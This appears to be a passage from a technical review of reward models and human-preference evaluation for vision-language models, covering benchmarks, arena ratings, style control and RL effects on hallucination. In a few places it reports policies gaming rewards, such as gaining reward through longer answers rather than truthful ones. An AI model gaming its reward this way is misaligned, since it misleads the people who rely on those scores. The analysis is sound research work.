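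$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(c_t \mid x, q, y, c_{<t}) \;-\; \log \sigma\big(r(x,q,y_w,c_w) - r(x,q,y_l,c_l)\big)$$

During training, the scoring part receives critiques based on the reasons annotators wrote. These were accurate but terse, so GPT-4o expanded them, under instructions not to add new claims. In use, the scoring part has to rely on critiques the model writes itself.

| Version of the reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Questions with every pair correct |
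|---|---|---|
| Score only | 75% | 50% |
| Trained on annotators' notes | 79% | 57% |
| Trained on expanded notes | 85% | 67% |
| Given annotators' notes when scoring | 93% | 87% |

The last row is not a fair test, because the notes come from the people whose ranking the model has to predict. Still, it suggests that about half of the remaining errors came from bad critiques rather than bad scoring. The test has only 170 pairs, so the increase from 75% to 79% represents about seven pairs. Averaging the scores from several critiques of the same answer made the results worse, because an occasional inaccurate critique skewed the average.

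### A judge that compares two answers

A generative judge receives the question and two answers and writes which answer is better, rather than producing a score through a scalar head. R1-Reward, a 7-billion-parameter judge from 2025, writes out its reasoning, then gives a verdict of 1 or 2. Since annotators have already labelled the better answer, a rule can check the verdict, and developers can train the judge itself by RL with a verifiable reward.

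Preference pairs with images are scarce. *MSRL* (2026) therefore trains the judge in stages, starting with RL on text-only comparisons, so that the final stage on images needs much less multimodal data. More text can then improve the judge even without new image data.

*BaseReward* (2025) independently supports this idea. In it, Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained the same scalar-head model separately on each of 11 datasets. The model averaged 71.5% across three image benchmarks when trained on 63,000 text-only pairs, and 64.0% when trained on MMPR, a collection of 2 million multimodal pairs. On hallucination, however, the text-trained version scored 62.6% and the MMPR version 95.5%. A reward model seems to learn a good deal about reasoning and safety from text, but much less about checking an answer against an image.

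*Rationale Matters* (2026) focuses on the criteria that a judge model writes before giving its verdict. It uses a second, proxy model to guide training towards better criteria. The resulting judge scored 93.1% on the hallucination part of one benchmark, compared with 85.7% for R1-Reward.

Judge models that compare answers in pairs and write out their reasoning are slower than reward models that score each answer directly. To rank eight answers to one question, Zhang, Yang and colleagues ran R1-Reward on all 56 ordered pairs, generating written reasoning each time. They used both orders of each pair because R1-Reward's preference can change when the answers swap places. A model with a scalar head needs only eight passes, one per answer, and generates no text.

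### Scoring the steps or checking the answer

A long answer can reach the right conclusion through bad reasoning. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) found this while building the benchmark *Multimodal RewardBench*. They sampled answers to exam and mathematics questions, kept those with the right final answer and asked experts to check the working. They then removed 40% of the samples because the experts objected to them.

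Some developers therefore score each reasoning step. They can get these scores without annotators by stopping an answer after each step, having a model finish it several times, and counting how often the final answer is right. Suppose seven of eight continuations are right after "the 2019 bar is 40", but only one is right after "the 2020 bar is 25". The drop suggests that the model misread the second bar. RL can then lower the probability of that step alone. The method needs many extra samples and misses misreadings that don't affect the final answer.

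A verifiable reward checks only the final answer, so it needs no annotators or second network. It tracks correctness, but people care about other things too. To measure the difference, Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO under several rewards. One was a hybrid of a verifiable reward and their reward model, BaseReward, which has a scalar head that outputs a single score. The hybrid reward is 1 when the answer matches the reference, and otherwise it is BaseReward's score, scaled to between 0 and 1.

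| Reward used in training | MathVista (mathematics with images) | MMStar (general questions) | WildVision (conversation; win rate by a model judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No RL | 61.8 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| Rule | 63.1 | 55.7 | 46.4 |
| R1-Reward | 61.2 | 55.7 | 51.4 |
| BaseReward | 60.9 | 56.3 | 54.0 |
| Hybrid | 64.3 | 56.9 | 54.0 |

The rule improved mathematics and hurt conversation, while BaseReward did the opposite. The hybrid did at least as well as either on all three tests. But because the reward model's scores have no fixed zero, the hybrid could in principle give every wrong answer to some questions a reward close to 1, leaving little difference between wrong and right answers.

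### How benchmarks test reward models

A reward-model benchmark is a set of preference pairs with trusted labels, and a reward model's score is the share of pairs it ranks correctly. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) names three main benchmarks for VLMs. As released, VL-RewardBench contains 1,247 pairs, Multimodal RewardBench contains 4,711, and the MM-RLHF benchmark contains 170.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) built *VL-RewardBench* to be hard. For general questions and hallucination, they had four small VLMs judge a large pool of existing preference pairs and kept only those that all four got wrong. Five graduate students then cut 3,785 pairs to 932 by removing those that were badly labelled or ambiguous. For reasoning, GPT-4o drafted labels for 318 further pairs and the students checked them.

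This selection makes the scores easy to misread. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 28%, far below chance, but it was one of the four models used to pick the pairs. Li, Wei and colleagues found that Gemini models scored above 95% on pairs drawn at random from the same sources, so GPT-4o's 66% doesn't mean that it misjudges a third of ordinary comparisons. They recommend a macro average, which gives equal weight to the benchmark's three parts, because hallucination makes up 60% of the benchmark.

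Multimodal RewardBench is broader, covering general correctness, general preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and short questions about images. For the exam and mathematics questions, both answers in a pair come from the same model, one right and one wrong, so a reward model can't succeed by recognising which model writes better. Yasunaga and colleagues hired experts to check the long answers. They left 500 pairs about hateful memes out of the release for licensing reasons.

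The MM-RLHF benchmark takes ten questions from each category of that dataset. Besides accuracy, it reports Acc+, the share of questions for which the reward model ranks every pair correctly. With 170 pairs, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about six points. The true margin is wider because the pairs overlap. Scores also depend on the test set-up. GPT-4o scored 74% on the benchmark in *MM-RLHF* and 58% in *BaseReward*.

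People don't always agree, which limits what these scores can show. On a sample of 100 pairs from VL-RewardBench, agreement between annotators averaged 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Yasunaga and colleagues' work, three annotators at first agreed unanimously on whether an answer was correct in only 61% of cases. Telling them to focus on major errors and omissions raised this to 75%. The team dropped comparisons on which all three disagreed or the majority saw no difference. A high score therefore shows that a reward model agrees with people where people agree with each other, but many real preferences are less clear-cut.

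### The ranking depends on the benchmark

In February 2025, the best models on Multimodal RewardBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 72%. R1-Reward reached 82.2% later that year, and *Rationale Matters* reported 85.6% in March 2026. On VL-RewardBench, the best score rose from 67.2% in November 2024 to 82.2% for BaseReward in 2025, or 84.4% for two versions of it combined. The judge in *Rationale Matters* outscored BaseReward on Multimodal RewardBench but scored lower on VL-RewardBench, at 75.2%.

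A small reward model trained for the task can outscore a much larger general-purpose model. *Learning What Matters* (2026) lists Skywork-VL Reward, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, at 73.0% on VL-RewardBench. The general-purpose Qwen2-VL-72B, about ten times larger, scored 39.5%. But MM-RLHF's reward model, also with 7 billion parameters, scored only 50.2%, which is no better than guessing.

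*BaseReward* gives results for the same models on all three benchmarks:

| Model | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.3 | 71.9 | 82.4 |
| IXC-2.5-Reward | 65.8 | 66.6 | 71.2 |
| MM-RLHF-Reward | 50.2 | 67.1 | 82.0 |
| R1-Reward | 71.9 | 82.2 | 80.6 |
| BaseReward | 82.2 | 72.8 | 91.8 |

MM-RLHF-Reward comes last on VL-RewardBench but nearly ties for second on the benchmark drawn from its own dataset. BaseReward leads on two benchmarks and trails R1-Reward by nine points on the third. Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute that gap mainly to a lack of coding examples in their training data.

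The choice of benchmark also decides which design looks best. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained the main designs on the same 200,000 or so pairs, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model:

| Design | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | 64.5 | 75.6 |
| Critique, then score | 63.9 | 62.8 |
| Judge giving only a verdict | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| Judge with reasoning, before RL | 72.5 | 64.1 |
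| Judge with reasoning, after RL | 82.2 | 71.4 |

RL improved the reasoning judge on both benchmarks. The critique design did badly, even though critiques had helped in *MM-RLHF*. Zhang, Yang and colleagues used critiques written by GPT-4o instead of by people, and blame their quality for the gap.

The reasoning judge scores almost 18 points higher than the scalar head on Multimodal RewardBench, and about 12 of those points come from two of the seven categories, coding and bias. The bias questions are of the form "Is this person rich or poor?", and the right answer is "unclear". Li, Fan and colleagues found that a reward model's preference for long or short answers can determine its score on these questions. Two of their models, trained with the same recipe but different in size, scored 99.8% and 18.7%. The smaller model favoured shorter answers and the larger favoured longer ones.

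Overlap between training and test data is another problem. VL-RewardBench includes pairs from public preference datasets that developers also use to train reward models. Li, Fan and colleagues found that 326 of the benchmark's 1,247 pairs overlap with RLAIF-V, a popular training set. Models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored about 80% on the overlapping pairs, compared with 60% to 64% for other models, but did no better than those models on the remaining pairs. RLAIF-V is also one of BaseReward's seven training sets, so memorization may account for part of its 92% score on hallucination.

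Some differences in reward models' benchmark scores are probably noise. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that a two-layer head with a nonlinear function between the layers beat a single layer by 5.3 points on VL-RewardBench and 5.8 on the MM-RLHF benchmark. They also tried two layers without the nonlinear function. Such a head can compute only what a single layer can, yet it scored 2.9 points higher than the single layer on the MM-RLHF benchmark. This suggests that gaps of about three points on that benchmark deserve little weight. The final model, BaseReward, uses the nonlinear version and 2.8 million training pairs.

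### Does a better benchmark score make a more useful reward?

Li, Wei and colleagues offer the main evidence that a VLM's score on VL-RewardBench predicts how well it chooses between answers. They had six VLMs each pick the best of eight answers to questions from MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level problems with images. This procedure, called best-of-N selection, changes no weights. The VLMs that scored higher on VL-RewardBench also picked better answers, with correlations of 0.91 and 0.95 for the two models that wrote the answers. When GPT-4o chose the answers, the accuracy of one of those two models rose from 35.7% to 52.5%.

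With only six judges, an observed correlation of 0.91 is, by a standard calculation, compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 0.99. The judges also ranged from weak to very strong general models, and a model that can solve MMMU-Pro problems will be good at spotting the right answers to them. Part of VL-RewardBench also comes from MMMU-Pro. The result shows that strong models make better judges than weak ones, but it gives little help in choosing between two specialised reward models with similar scores.

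*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, from October 2026, tests that harder case. Li, Fan and colleagues kept a Qwen3-VL model frozen and trained only a linear head on one of its intermediate layers:

$$r(x,q,y) = w^\top \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} h_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the layer's vector for token $t$ of the answer, and $w$ contains the only trained weights (2,048 in the smallest model). The head learns from captions and altered copies of them. For example, it is trained to score "two brown horses beside a red fence" above the same caption with a blue fence. Nobody labelled any preferences for this training, although the team used a labelled benchmark to choose the layer. The largest version scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, 6.6 points above GPT-4o.

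They then trained two heads on different parts of these data. CLIP, a model that measures how well a caption matches an image, detects some alterations and misses others. One head learned from the alterations that lowered CLIP's score most, and the other from those that lowered it least. On five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, the heads scored about the same, at 59.7% and 60.3%. On the hallucination part of VL-RewardBench, the first head scored 72.0% and the second 78.4%. On the reasoning part, the first did better, with 63.4% against 56.8%.

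The hallucination gap is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real, though the team trained each head only once. The reasoning gap is based on fewer pairs and could be chance. Both gaps come from a second benchmark, so the experiment shows that an average on one benchmark can hide differences that appear on another. It doesn't show that the two heads would train different policies.

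The best-of-N tests are closer to real use. Li, Fan and colleagues sampled 16 captions per image and measured how many of the selected captions mentioned an absent object. Without selection the rate was 35% to 40%, and perfect selection would have reduced it to between 5% and 10%. Selecting with heads trained on altered captions barely changed the rate. These heads distinguished a caption from a copy with one planted error at least 93% of the time, but they could not identify the most truthful of 16 unaltered captions. On a set of hard questions answered by an 8-billion-parameter model, the smaller head selected better answers than the larger one, although the larger had scored higher on VL-RewardBench.

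Training a head on the policy's own mistakes worked better. The team used automatic checks to label 3,462 pairs of the policy's answers as right or wrong. The new head cut the rate of captions that mention an object missing from the image by 5.1 points, but its VL-RewardBench score fell from about 68% to 61.5%. Some of the training labels came from the same measure of missing objects, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds of error. Still, a reward model can get better at judging one policy's answers while getting worse at judging answers in general.

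The GRPO experiment in *BaseReward* used reward models for training, which is different from using them to pick an answer. Training with BaseReward produced a better policy than training with R1-Reward on seven of nine measures, mostly by about a point or less. VL-RewardBench and the MM-RLHF benchmark rank the two reward models in the same order, but Multimodal RewardBench ranks them in reverse. In *MM-RLHF*, better reward models brought only marginal gains when they ranked a model's own answers for DPO. Training on the human-annotated pairs worked far better, though stronger models had written the answers in those pairs.

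Li, Fan and colleagues also ran DPO on a 2-billion-parameter model, building preference pairs from its own answers using automatic checks, one of their reward heads, or random choice. Most such experiments lack the random control. Before training, 44.6% of captions mentioned an object that was not in the image. Afterwards the rate was 41.4% with the checks, 39.0% with the head and 41.2% with random pairs. The checks did no better than random pairs, and the head's lower rate is hard to interpret because the model trained with it also wrote captions that were 7% shorter. *BaseReward* did not test a random reward, so it is hard to know how much of its policy's improvement came from the quality of the scores.

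## How are human preferences between vision-language models measured?

A reward model's scores can rise during RL without people liking the answers any better, so researchers need to test a trained VLM with a measure of preference that wasn't used in its training. They can let the public vote between anonymous models, pay raters to compare answers under written instructions, or have another model judge the answers in place of people.

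### Votes between anonymous models

On Chatbot Arena, a free website that opened in 2023, a visitor asks a question, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024). *WildVision* (2024) applied the same design to images that users upload. Chatbot Arena added images in June 2024 and gathered 17,429 votes in two weeks, according to *The Multimodal Arena is Here!* (2024), a post by LMSYS, the research group that ran the site. The project is now a company called Arena, which had counted 694,202 votes on 102 VLMs by 13 March 2026 (Arena, 2026).

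Voters choose the images and questions themselves. *VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) analysed 30,000 of these comparisons, called battles, from about 14,000 people. The researchers think most users lived in North America, Europe or East Asia and worked in science or engineering. Compared with people chatting to a single model, voters asked more often for captions, jokes and stories, and less often for help with homework or diagrams. Medical images and help for people with poor sight were rare. An arena rating therefore measures which answers these people prefer to the questions they choose to ask. Nobody tells them to check the facts, and Chou and colleagues stress that the votes measure preference, not accuracy.

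To test the votes, the team asked four PhD students to judge 516 battles. Model ratings based on the students' choices had a correlation of 0.88 with ratings based on the public's. Agreement on single battles, excluding ties, was lower, at 0.72 between users and students and 0.77 among the students. Much of the noise in single votes averages out over thousands of battles, but a preference that most voters share, such as one for long answers, does not.

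### From votes to ratings

A model's raw share of wins depends on which opponents it met. Arenas therefore fit the Bradley–Terry model again, this time with one strength per model instead of one score per answer. On the Elo scale, familiar from chess, the formula is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. If A leads by 100 points, the power of ten is $10^{-0.25} \approx 0.56$, and A should win $1/1.56 \approx 64\%$ of comparisons. If B also leads C by 100 points, A should beat C 76% of the time, even if the two have never met.

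In March 2026, the top two models on Vision Arena, both from Google, had ratings of 1288 and 1279. A nine-point lead implies winning 51% of battles. The top model's 43-point lead over the tenth implies 56%, and its 405-point lead over the last implies 91%. A user may therefore see almost no difference between models with neighbouring ranks. The list also changes quickly. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were added to the vision leaderboard in September 2026.

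### Confidence intervals and ties

Suppose model A beats model B in 64 of 100 battles. A's estimated lead is 100 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30 to 175. With 10,000 battles and the same win rate, the interval narrows to about 7 points on either side of the estimate. Confirming a nine-point lead would take roughly 5,700 direct battles.

With many models, the calculation is more complicated. Chou and colleagues used bootstrapping, which means randomly resampling the existing votes many times, refitting the ratings each time and measuring how much they vary. In July 2025, Arena switched to a direct formula and found that it gave nearly the same intervals. Arena also began giving more weight to battles between rarely seen models then. This widened the intervals and produced more tied ranks, especially on the vision leaderboard, where each model has fewer votes. In the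 March 2026 table, the first-placed model could plausibly rank anywhere from 1st to 4th, and the sixth-placed model anywhere from 3rd to 16th.

Voters can also declare a tie, and how ties are counted affects the ratings. If model A wins 50 battles, loses 20 and ties 30, dropping the ties gives it a win rate of 71% and a lead of about 160 points. Counting each tie as half a win for both models gives it 65% and a lead of about 108.

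Since May 2026, the ratings have included votes from ordinary chats that Arena converts into battles partway through. These votes are never ties, because Arena discards the battles that users skip. Users in these battles tended to favour the answer on the left. Models also did better if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena corrects for both biases by adding a term for each to the Bradley–Terry regression.

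### Adjusting for length and formatting

The same technique can adjust for style. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features of the answers to the regression: length, headers, bold text and lists. In simplified form,

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma^\top z)$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths before conversion to Elo points, $z$ lists the differences in style between the two answers, and $\gamma$ measures how much each difference sways voters. The length feature is the difference between the answers' token counts divided by their sum, so answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02.

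For example, suppose models A and B are equally strong, but A's answers are usually three times as long as B's, a length difference of 0.5. If $\gamma$ for length is 1, A wins $\sigma(0.5) \approx 62\%$ of battles. An ordinary rating would put A about 87 points ahead, while a style-controlled rating would give both models the same score. The regression can separate length from strength only because lengths vary from battle to battle.

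Chou and colleagues applied style control to VLMs and found that length affected votes far more than formatting did. The length coefficient was 0.27 overall, 0.46 for captions and 0.19 for homework, while the overall coefficient for bold text was 0.05. They suspect that most VLMs describe a picture adequately, so voters choose on style. Voters called both answers bad in 11% of caption battles and 31% of homework battles, which fits that explanation. With style control, InternVL and Reka Flash, which wrote unusually long answers, fell in most categories, while Claude 3 Haiku and MiniCPM rose.

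Adjusting votes for answer length matters for RL because RL can make answers longer, as Sun and colleagues found with LLaVA-RLHF, and a model could gain votes for length alone. But the adjustment can also remove credit that a model deserves. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang point out that a step-by-step explanation may be both longer and better, and a regression on past votes can't fully separate the effects of length and quality. They propose randomised trials to measure the effect of length directly.

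The choice of features is also partly a matter of judgement. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues add emojis and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time. A style-controlled rating estimates how often people would prefer a model if both answers looked alike, which may differ from how often they prefer it in practice.

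### Choosing the best of many versions

Arena rankings can also be biased by which models companies enter, and style control does not correct for this. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited Chatbot Arena using data on 2 million battles and 243 models. They found that a few companies could test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

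Reporting only the best of several versions' noisy scores inflates the result, even when all the versions are equally good. If each score has a 95% interval of plus or minus 10 points, the best of 27 identical versions will score about 10 points too high on average. Vision Arena is more susceptible to this than the text leaderboard because it has fewer votes per model, which makes its scores noisier.

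Singh and colleagues also estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all arena data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. In their experiment, raising the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from arena questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%. A high rating can therefore partly reflect training on the kinds of questions arena users ask.

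The organisers had also removed 205 models, most of them open models, without telling their developers. Bradley–Terry ratings assume that one model's chance of beating another stays fixed, so removing models while the questions and opponents keep changing makes the ratings less reliable.

Many of the team work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they disclose. Their evidence that selection inflates scores is still persuasive, because the effect follows from simple statistics. They recommend publishing every score and limiting private versions to about three at a time. In September 2025, Arena began labeling the scores of anonymously tested models "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release. Those votes should remove much of the inflation, although the label doesn't show how many versions a company tried.

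### Raters with written instructions

A research team comparing an SFT model with its RL version can rarely collect thousands of public votes, and it may want to measure something narrower than general appeal. It can instead hire raters and choose the questions and criteria itself.

Sun and colleagues gave written instructions to the crowdworkers whose choices trained LLaVA-RLHF's reward model, telling them to put honesty before helpfulness. The instructions defined honesty as giving accurate information and expressing uncertainty without misleading the user. The questions came from LLaVA's training data. The same instructions would also work for testing models.

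Which answer a rater prefers can depend on the criteria. When asked where the airport photograph was taken, LLaVA-RLHF named George Bush Intercontinental Airport and described the luggage in the scene. Sun and colleagues present this as a more helpful answer. But the slogan quoted in their reference answer mentions only Houston, which has two major airports. An arena voter might well reward the detail, while a rater following the form should check whether anything in the picture supports the airport's name.

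A win rate from hired raters applies only to the questions and instructions used. If raters prefer the RL model in 60% of comparisons, the result could mean fewer hallucinations, more helpful answers or some mixture. Separate scores for each quality, like those in Zhang, Yu and colleagues' MM-RLHF, make the cause easier to find. With only 100 comparisons, a 60% win rate has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is barely distinguishable from an even split.

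### Models that stand in for people

Model judges are cheap enough to grade every checkpoint, and four benchmarks use them in different ways. Liu, Li and colleagues, who built LLaVA, created LLaVA-Bench, and Sun and colleagues created MMHal-Bench. *OmniAlign-V* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduced MM-AlignBench, and Chou and colleagues built VisionArena-Bench from arena questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Judge | What the judge compares the answer with | Score |
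|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench (COCO) | 90 on 30 images | Text-only GPT-4 | GPT-4's answer, written from a description of the image | Percentage of GPT-4's score |
| LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild) | 60 on 24 images | Text-only GPT-4 | GPT-4's answer, written from a description of the image | Percentage of GPT-4's score |
| MMHal-Bench | 96 | Text-only GPT-4 | A list of image contents and a human-written answer | Average out of 6; share of answers with a hallucination |
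| MM-AlignBench | 252 | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet's answer | How often the judge prefers the tested model |
| VisionArena-Bench | 500 | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo's answer | Bradley–Terry rating |

On LLaVA-Bench, the judge gives the VLM's answer and GPT-4's answer each a score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. The VLM's final score is its average as a percentage of GPT-4's, so a VLM that averages 6.8 when GPT-4 averages 8 gets 85%. This is not the percentage of answers that are right, and it can exceed 100% if the VLM averages higher than GPT-4.

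The judge never receives the image, so it can't check anything the description leaves out. One In-the-Wild question is whether a fridge contains strawberry-flavoured yogurt. LLaVA said yes, which Liu, Li and colleagues count as an error because the fridge contains strawberries and yogurt separately. But the description lists the flavour of one yogurt as unknown, so a careful judge could not rule out LLaVA's answer.

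MMHal-Bench has one question for each combination of eight question types, such as counting or spatial relations, and twelve object topics, such as food or vehicles. Sun and colleagues chose questions that made an early version of LLaVA hallucinate. They warn that short or evasive answers can score well because they make few claims that could be wrong. For example, the answer "An airport" would avoid hallucination but be of little use to someone who wanted to know which city the airport was in. They therefore recommend using MMHal-Bench with LLaVA-Bench, which also rewards helpfulness and detail. With only 96 questions, a hallucination rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points.

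MM-AlignBench uses open-ended questions on varied images. The *OmniAlign-V* project page describes its 252 samples as human-annotated, but GPT-4o grades the answers. A score of 50% means GPT-4o rated the tested model's answers as highly as Claude 3 Sonnet's. Chou and colleagues' 2024 ranking put Claude 3 Sonnet only tenth of 17 VLMs, so strong recent models probably win most comparisons, which makes them hard to tell apart.

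### How closely judges agree with people

Sun and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with people in 94% of cases about whether an answer on MMHal-Bench contained a hallucination. The answers came from two models, and the questions were designed to elicit hallucinations from one of them, a version of LLaVA. A judge that always answered "hallucination" would have been right about most of that model's answers, so the 94% is weaker evidence of GPT-4's reliability as a judge than it seems, particularly for newer models, whose errors are rarer and subtler.

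A judge's consistency is easier to show than its accuracy, and a consistent judge can still make the same mistake every time. When GPT-4 graded one fixed set of LLaVA's answers three times, the overall LLaVA-Bench score had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. The standard deviation was 2.0 points when LLaVA generated new answers for each run.

VisionArena-Bench allows a broader comparison between automatic judgments and human preferences. GPT-4o judges each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, to reduce position bias. For 16 VLMs, the resulting ranking had a 97.3% correlation with Arena's public leaderboard, compared with 80.2% for WildVision-Bench, an earlier benchmark built from WildVision's chats. The paper also reports Kendall's tau, which implies that VisionArena-Bench ordered about 6 of the 120 possible pairs of models differently from the leaderboard, and WildVision-Bench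 about 18.

Part of this agreement may come from preferences the judge and the voters share, such as a preference for long answers. For text models, *Style Outweighs Substance* found that model judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. The 16 VLMs also ranged from the best commercial systems to small open models, while an SFT model and its RL version are usually much closer in quality. A judge that can rank very different models may still fail to tell those two apart. To test whether it can, researchers would need people to compare answers from the same two checkpoints.

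## Does the reinforcement learning stage raise preference scores and reduce hallucination?

The RL stage usually raises the scores that model judges give a VLM's answers, but it reduces hallucination less reliably. False statements can become much rarer when the reward or the preference pairs target them directly, though some of that improvement may come from the model saying less.

### LLaVA-RLHF

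Sun and colleagues compared LLaVA-RLHF with the SFT model it started from. At 7 billion parameters, RL raised the LLaVA-Bench score from 86.3% of GPT-4's to 94.1%, and the MMHal-Bench score from 1.8 to 2.1 out of 6. The 13-billion-parameter version rose from 85.2% to 95.6% on LLaVA-Bench. Most of the gain came from questions that require reasoning about a picture, where the smaller model rose from 95.0% to 109.5%. Its scores on conversation and detailed description each rose by about four points. On MMBench, which tests accuracy with about 3,000 multiple-choice questions, the smaller model fell from 52.1% to 51.4% and the larger one rose from 57.5% to 60.1%.

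They also trained the smaller model with simpler rewards, which helps to explain the gain:

| Training | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | MMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 |
| PPO with a 7B reward model | 87.8 | 1.8 | 50.8 |
| PPO with a 13B reward model | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 |
| PPO with a 13B reward model and added facts | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 |

The larger reward model accounts for 5.6 of the 7.8 points gained on LLaVA-Bench but did not change the hallucination score. It also took images at 336×336 pixels instead of 256×256, so size was not the only difference between the reward models. Sun and colleagues think the policy had learned to earn reward with longer answers instead of more truthful ones. LLaVA-Bench would not detect this, because its judge rewards detail and never receives the image.

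Only the last step raised the MMHal-Bench score. But Sun and colleagues describe the penalties for length and for wrong choices as part of the same method, so the added facts may not account for the whole gain. A gain of 0.3 points on 96 questions could also be partly noise.

The team also used the reward model without RL, to filter out between 30% and 70% of LLaVA's original SFT data before fine-tuning on the rest. LLaVA-Bench scores were between 81.2% and 81.8%, barely above the 81.0% from the full data. One explanation they offer is that filtering gives the model no negative feedback about its own false statements.

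### MM-RLHF

In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang and colleagues asked whether learning from human preferences improves a VLM broadly or only in a few areas. They trained three small models with DPO on their 120,000 human-ranked pairs and tested them on 27 benchmarks. Their version of DPO varies $\beta$ from pair to pair:

$$\beta(\delta) = \beta_0\left(1 + w\,(1 - e^{-k\delta})\right)$$

Here $\delta$ is the reward model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the rejected one, and $\beta_0$, $w$ and $k$ are constants. The coefficient rises from $\beta_0$ when the scores are equal to nearly $(1+w)\beta_0$ when the gap is very large, so clear-cut preferences have more influence.

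These are some of the results for the largest model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild) | 90.7 | 97.9 |
| WildVision: win rate by a model judge | 15.2% | 37.2% |
| MMHal-Bench: average score out of 6 | 3.22 | 4.08 |
| MMHal-Bench: answers with a hallucination | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Object-HalBench: answers with a hallucination | 44.0% | 41.7% |
| OCRBench (reading text in images) | 62.3 | 69.3 |
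| MMStar (general questions) | 61.8 | 62.6 |
| MME-RealWorld (detailed, high-resolution images) | 48.4 | 47.0 |
| Safety: average failure rate on six tests | 40.2% | 13.9% |

The MMHal-Bench results show a gain in preference without a gain in accuracy. The average score rose by 0.86 after training, but GPT-4o found a hallucination in 37 of the 96 answers both before and after. Because the benchmark counts any score below 3 as a hallucination, the gain must have come from higher scores from GPT-4o within the hallucinated and non-hallucinated groups, with no net movement between them.

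Zhang and colleagues report that the 7B model improved by 19.5% in conversation and 60% in safety, but the average of its seven conversation scores rose from 70.1 to 79.7, or about 14%. A third of that rise came from the WildVision win rate. They also report that training at least halved unsafe behaviour, which is true for the 7B model but not for two smaller ones. The average failure rate fell only from 65.4% to 47.1% for LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B and from 46.6% to 38.9% for a small InternVL2 model. Outside conversation and safety, most scores changed by about a point or less.

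Some of the improvement may come from imitation, because stronger models wrote most of the answers in the preference pairs and the team added an SFT loss to DPO to stabilise training. Training with SFT alone on the same preferred answers would show how much the comparisons contributed.

### Errors counted by people

Two projects had people mark hallucinations in a model's answers before and after preference training. Both used MHumanEval, a set of 146 questions and image descriptions. Yu and colleagues created it for *RLHF-V* because existing tests covered only hallucinations about common objects or consisted mostly of short questions. They also had people check the answers on MMHal-Bench, because they found its written notes too incomplete for GPT-4 to detect hallucinations reliably. That finding conflicts with Sun and colleagues' report of 94% agreement between GPT-4 and people.

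| Model | Before | After SFT on human-written answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin 13B, trained with RLHF-V | 74.7% | 65.1% | 55.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, trained with RLAIF-V | 67.1% | – | 44.5% |
| OmniLMM-12B, trained with RLAIF-V | 52.7% | – | 35.6% |

The percentages are shares of answers with at least one hallucination. For RLHF-V, half of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning on VQAv2, a dataset of short questions with human-written answers. Fine-tuning and preference training seem to have fixed different errors. Fine-tuning reduced the share of answers with wrong numbers from 26.0% to 17.1% but didn't reduce false objects. Preference training then cut the share with false objects from 34.3% to 21.9% and the share with wrong positions from 17.1% to 7.5%.

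The overall drop of 9.6 points from preference training has a margin of error of about 11 points, because there are only 146 answers per model, if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. The combined drop of 19.2 points is clearly real. The paper's headline reduction of 34.8% is for false objects, compared with 26% across all types of hallucination. Applying the same data and method to LLaVA reduced its hallucination rate by only 5.9% in relative terms.

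In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) replaced the human annotators with an open model. This model split each answer into separate claims, turned each claim into a yes/no question about the image, and counted the claims that failed. The answer with fewer failures became the preferred one. Training ran for four rounds, each with new answers from the latest version of the model being trained. The 12B model improved even though it checked its own answers, probably because judging one claim is easier than writing a whole description without errors.

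Replacing the model's own preferred answers with human corrections raised the share of answers containing hallucinations on Object-HalBench from 10.1% to 25.7%. The human corrections were more accurate, but they also differed from the model's answers in style, which may have given DPO an easier pattern to learn than truthfulness.

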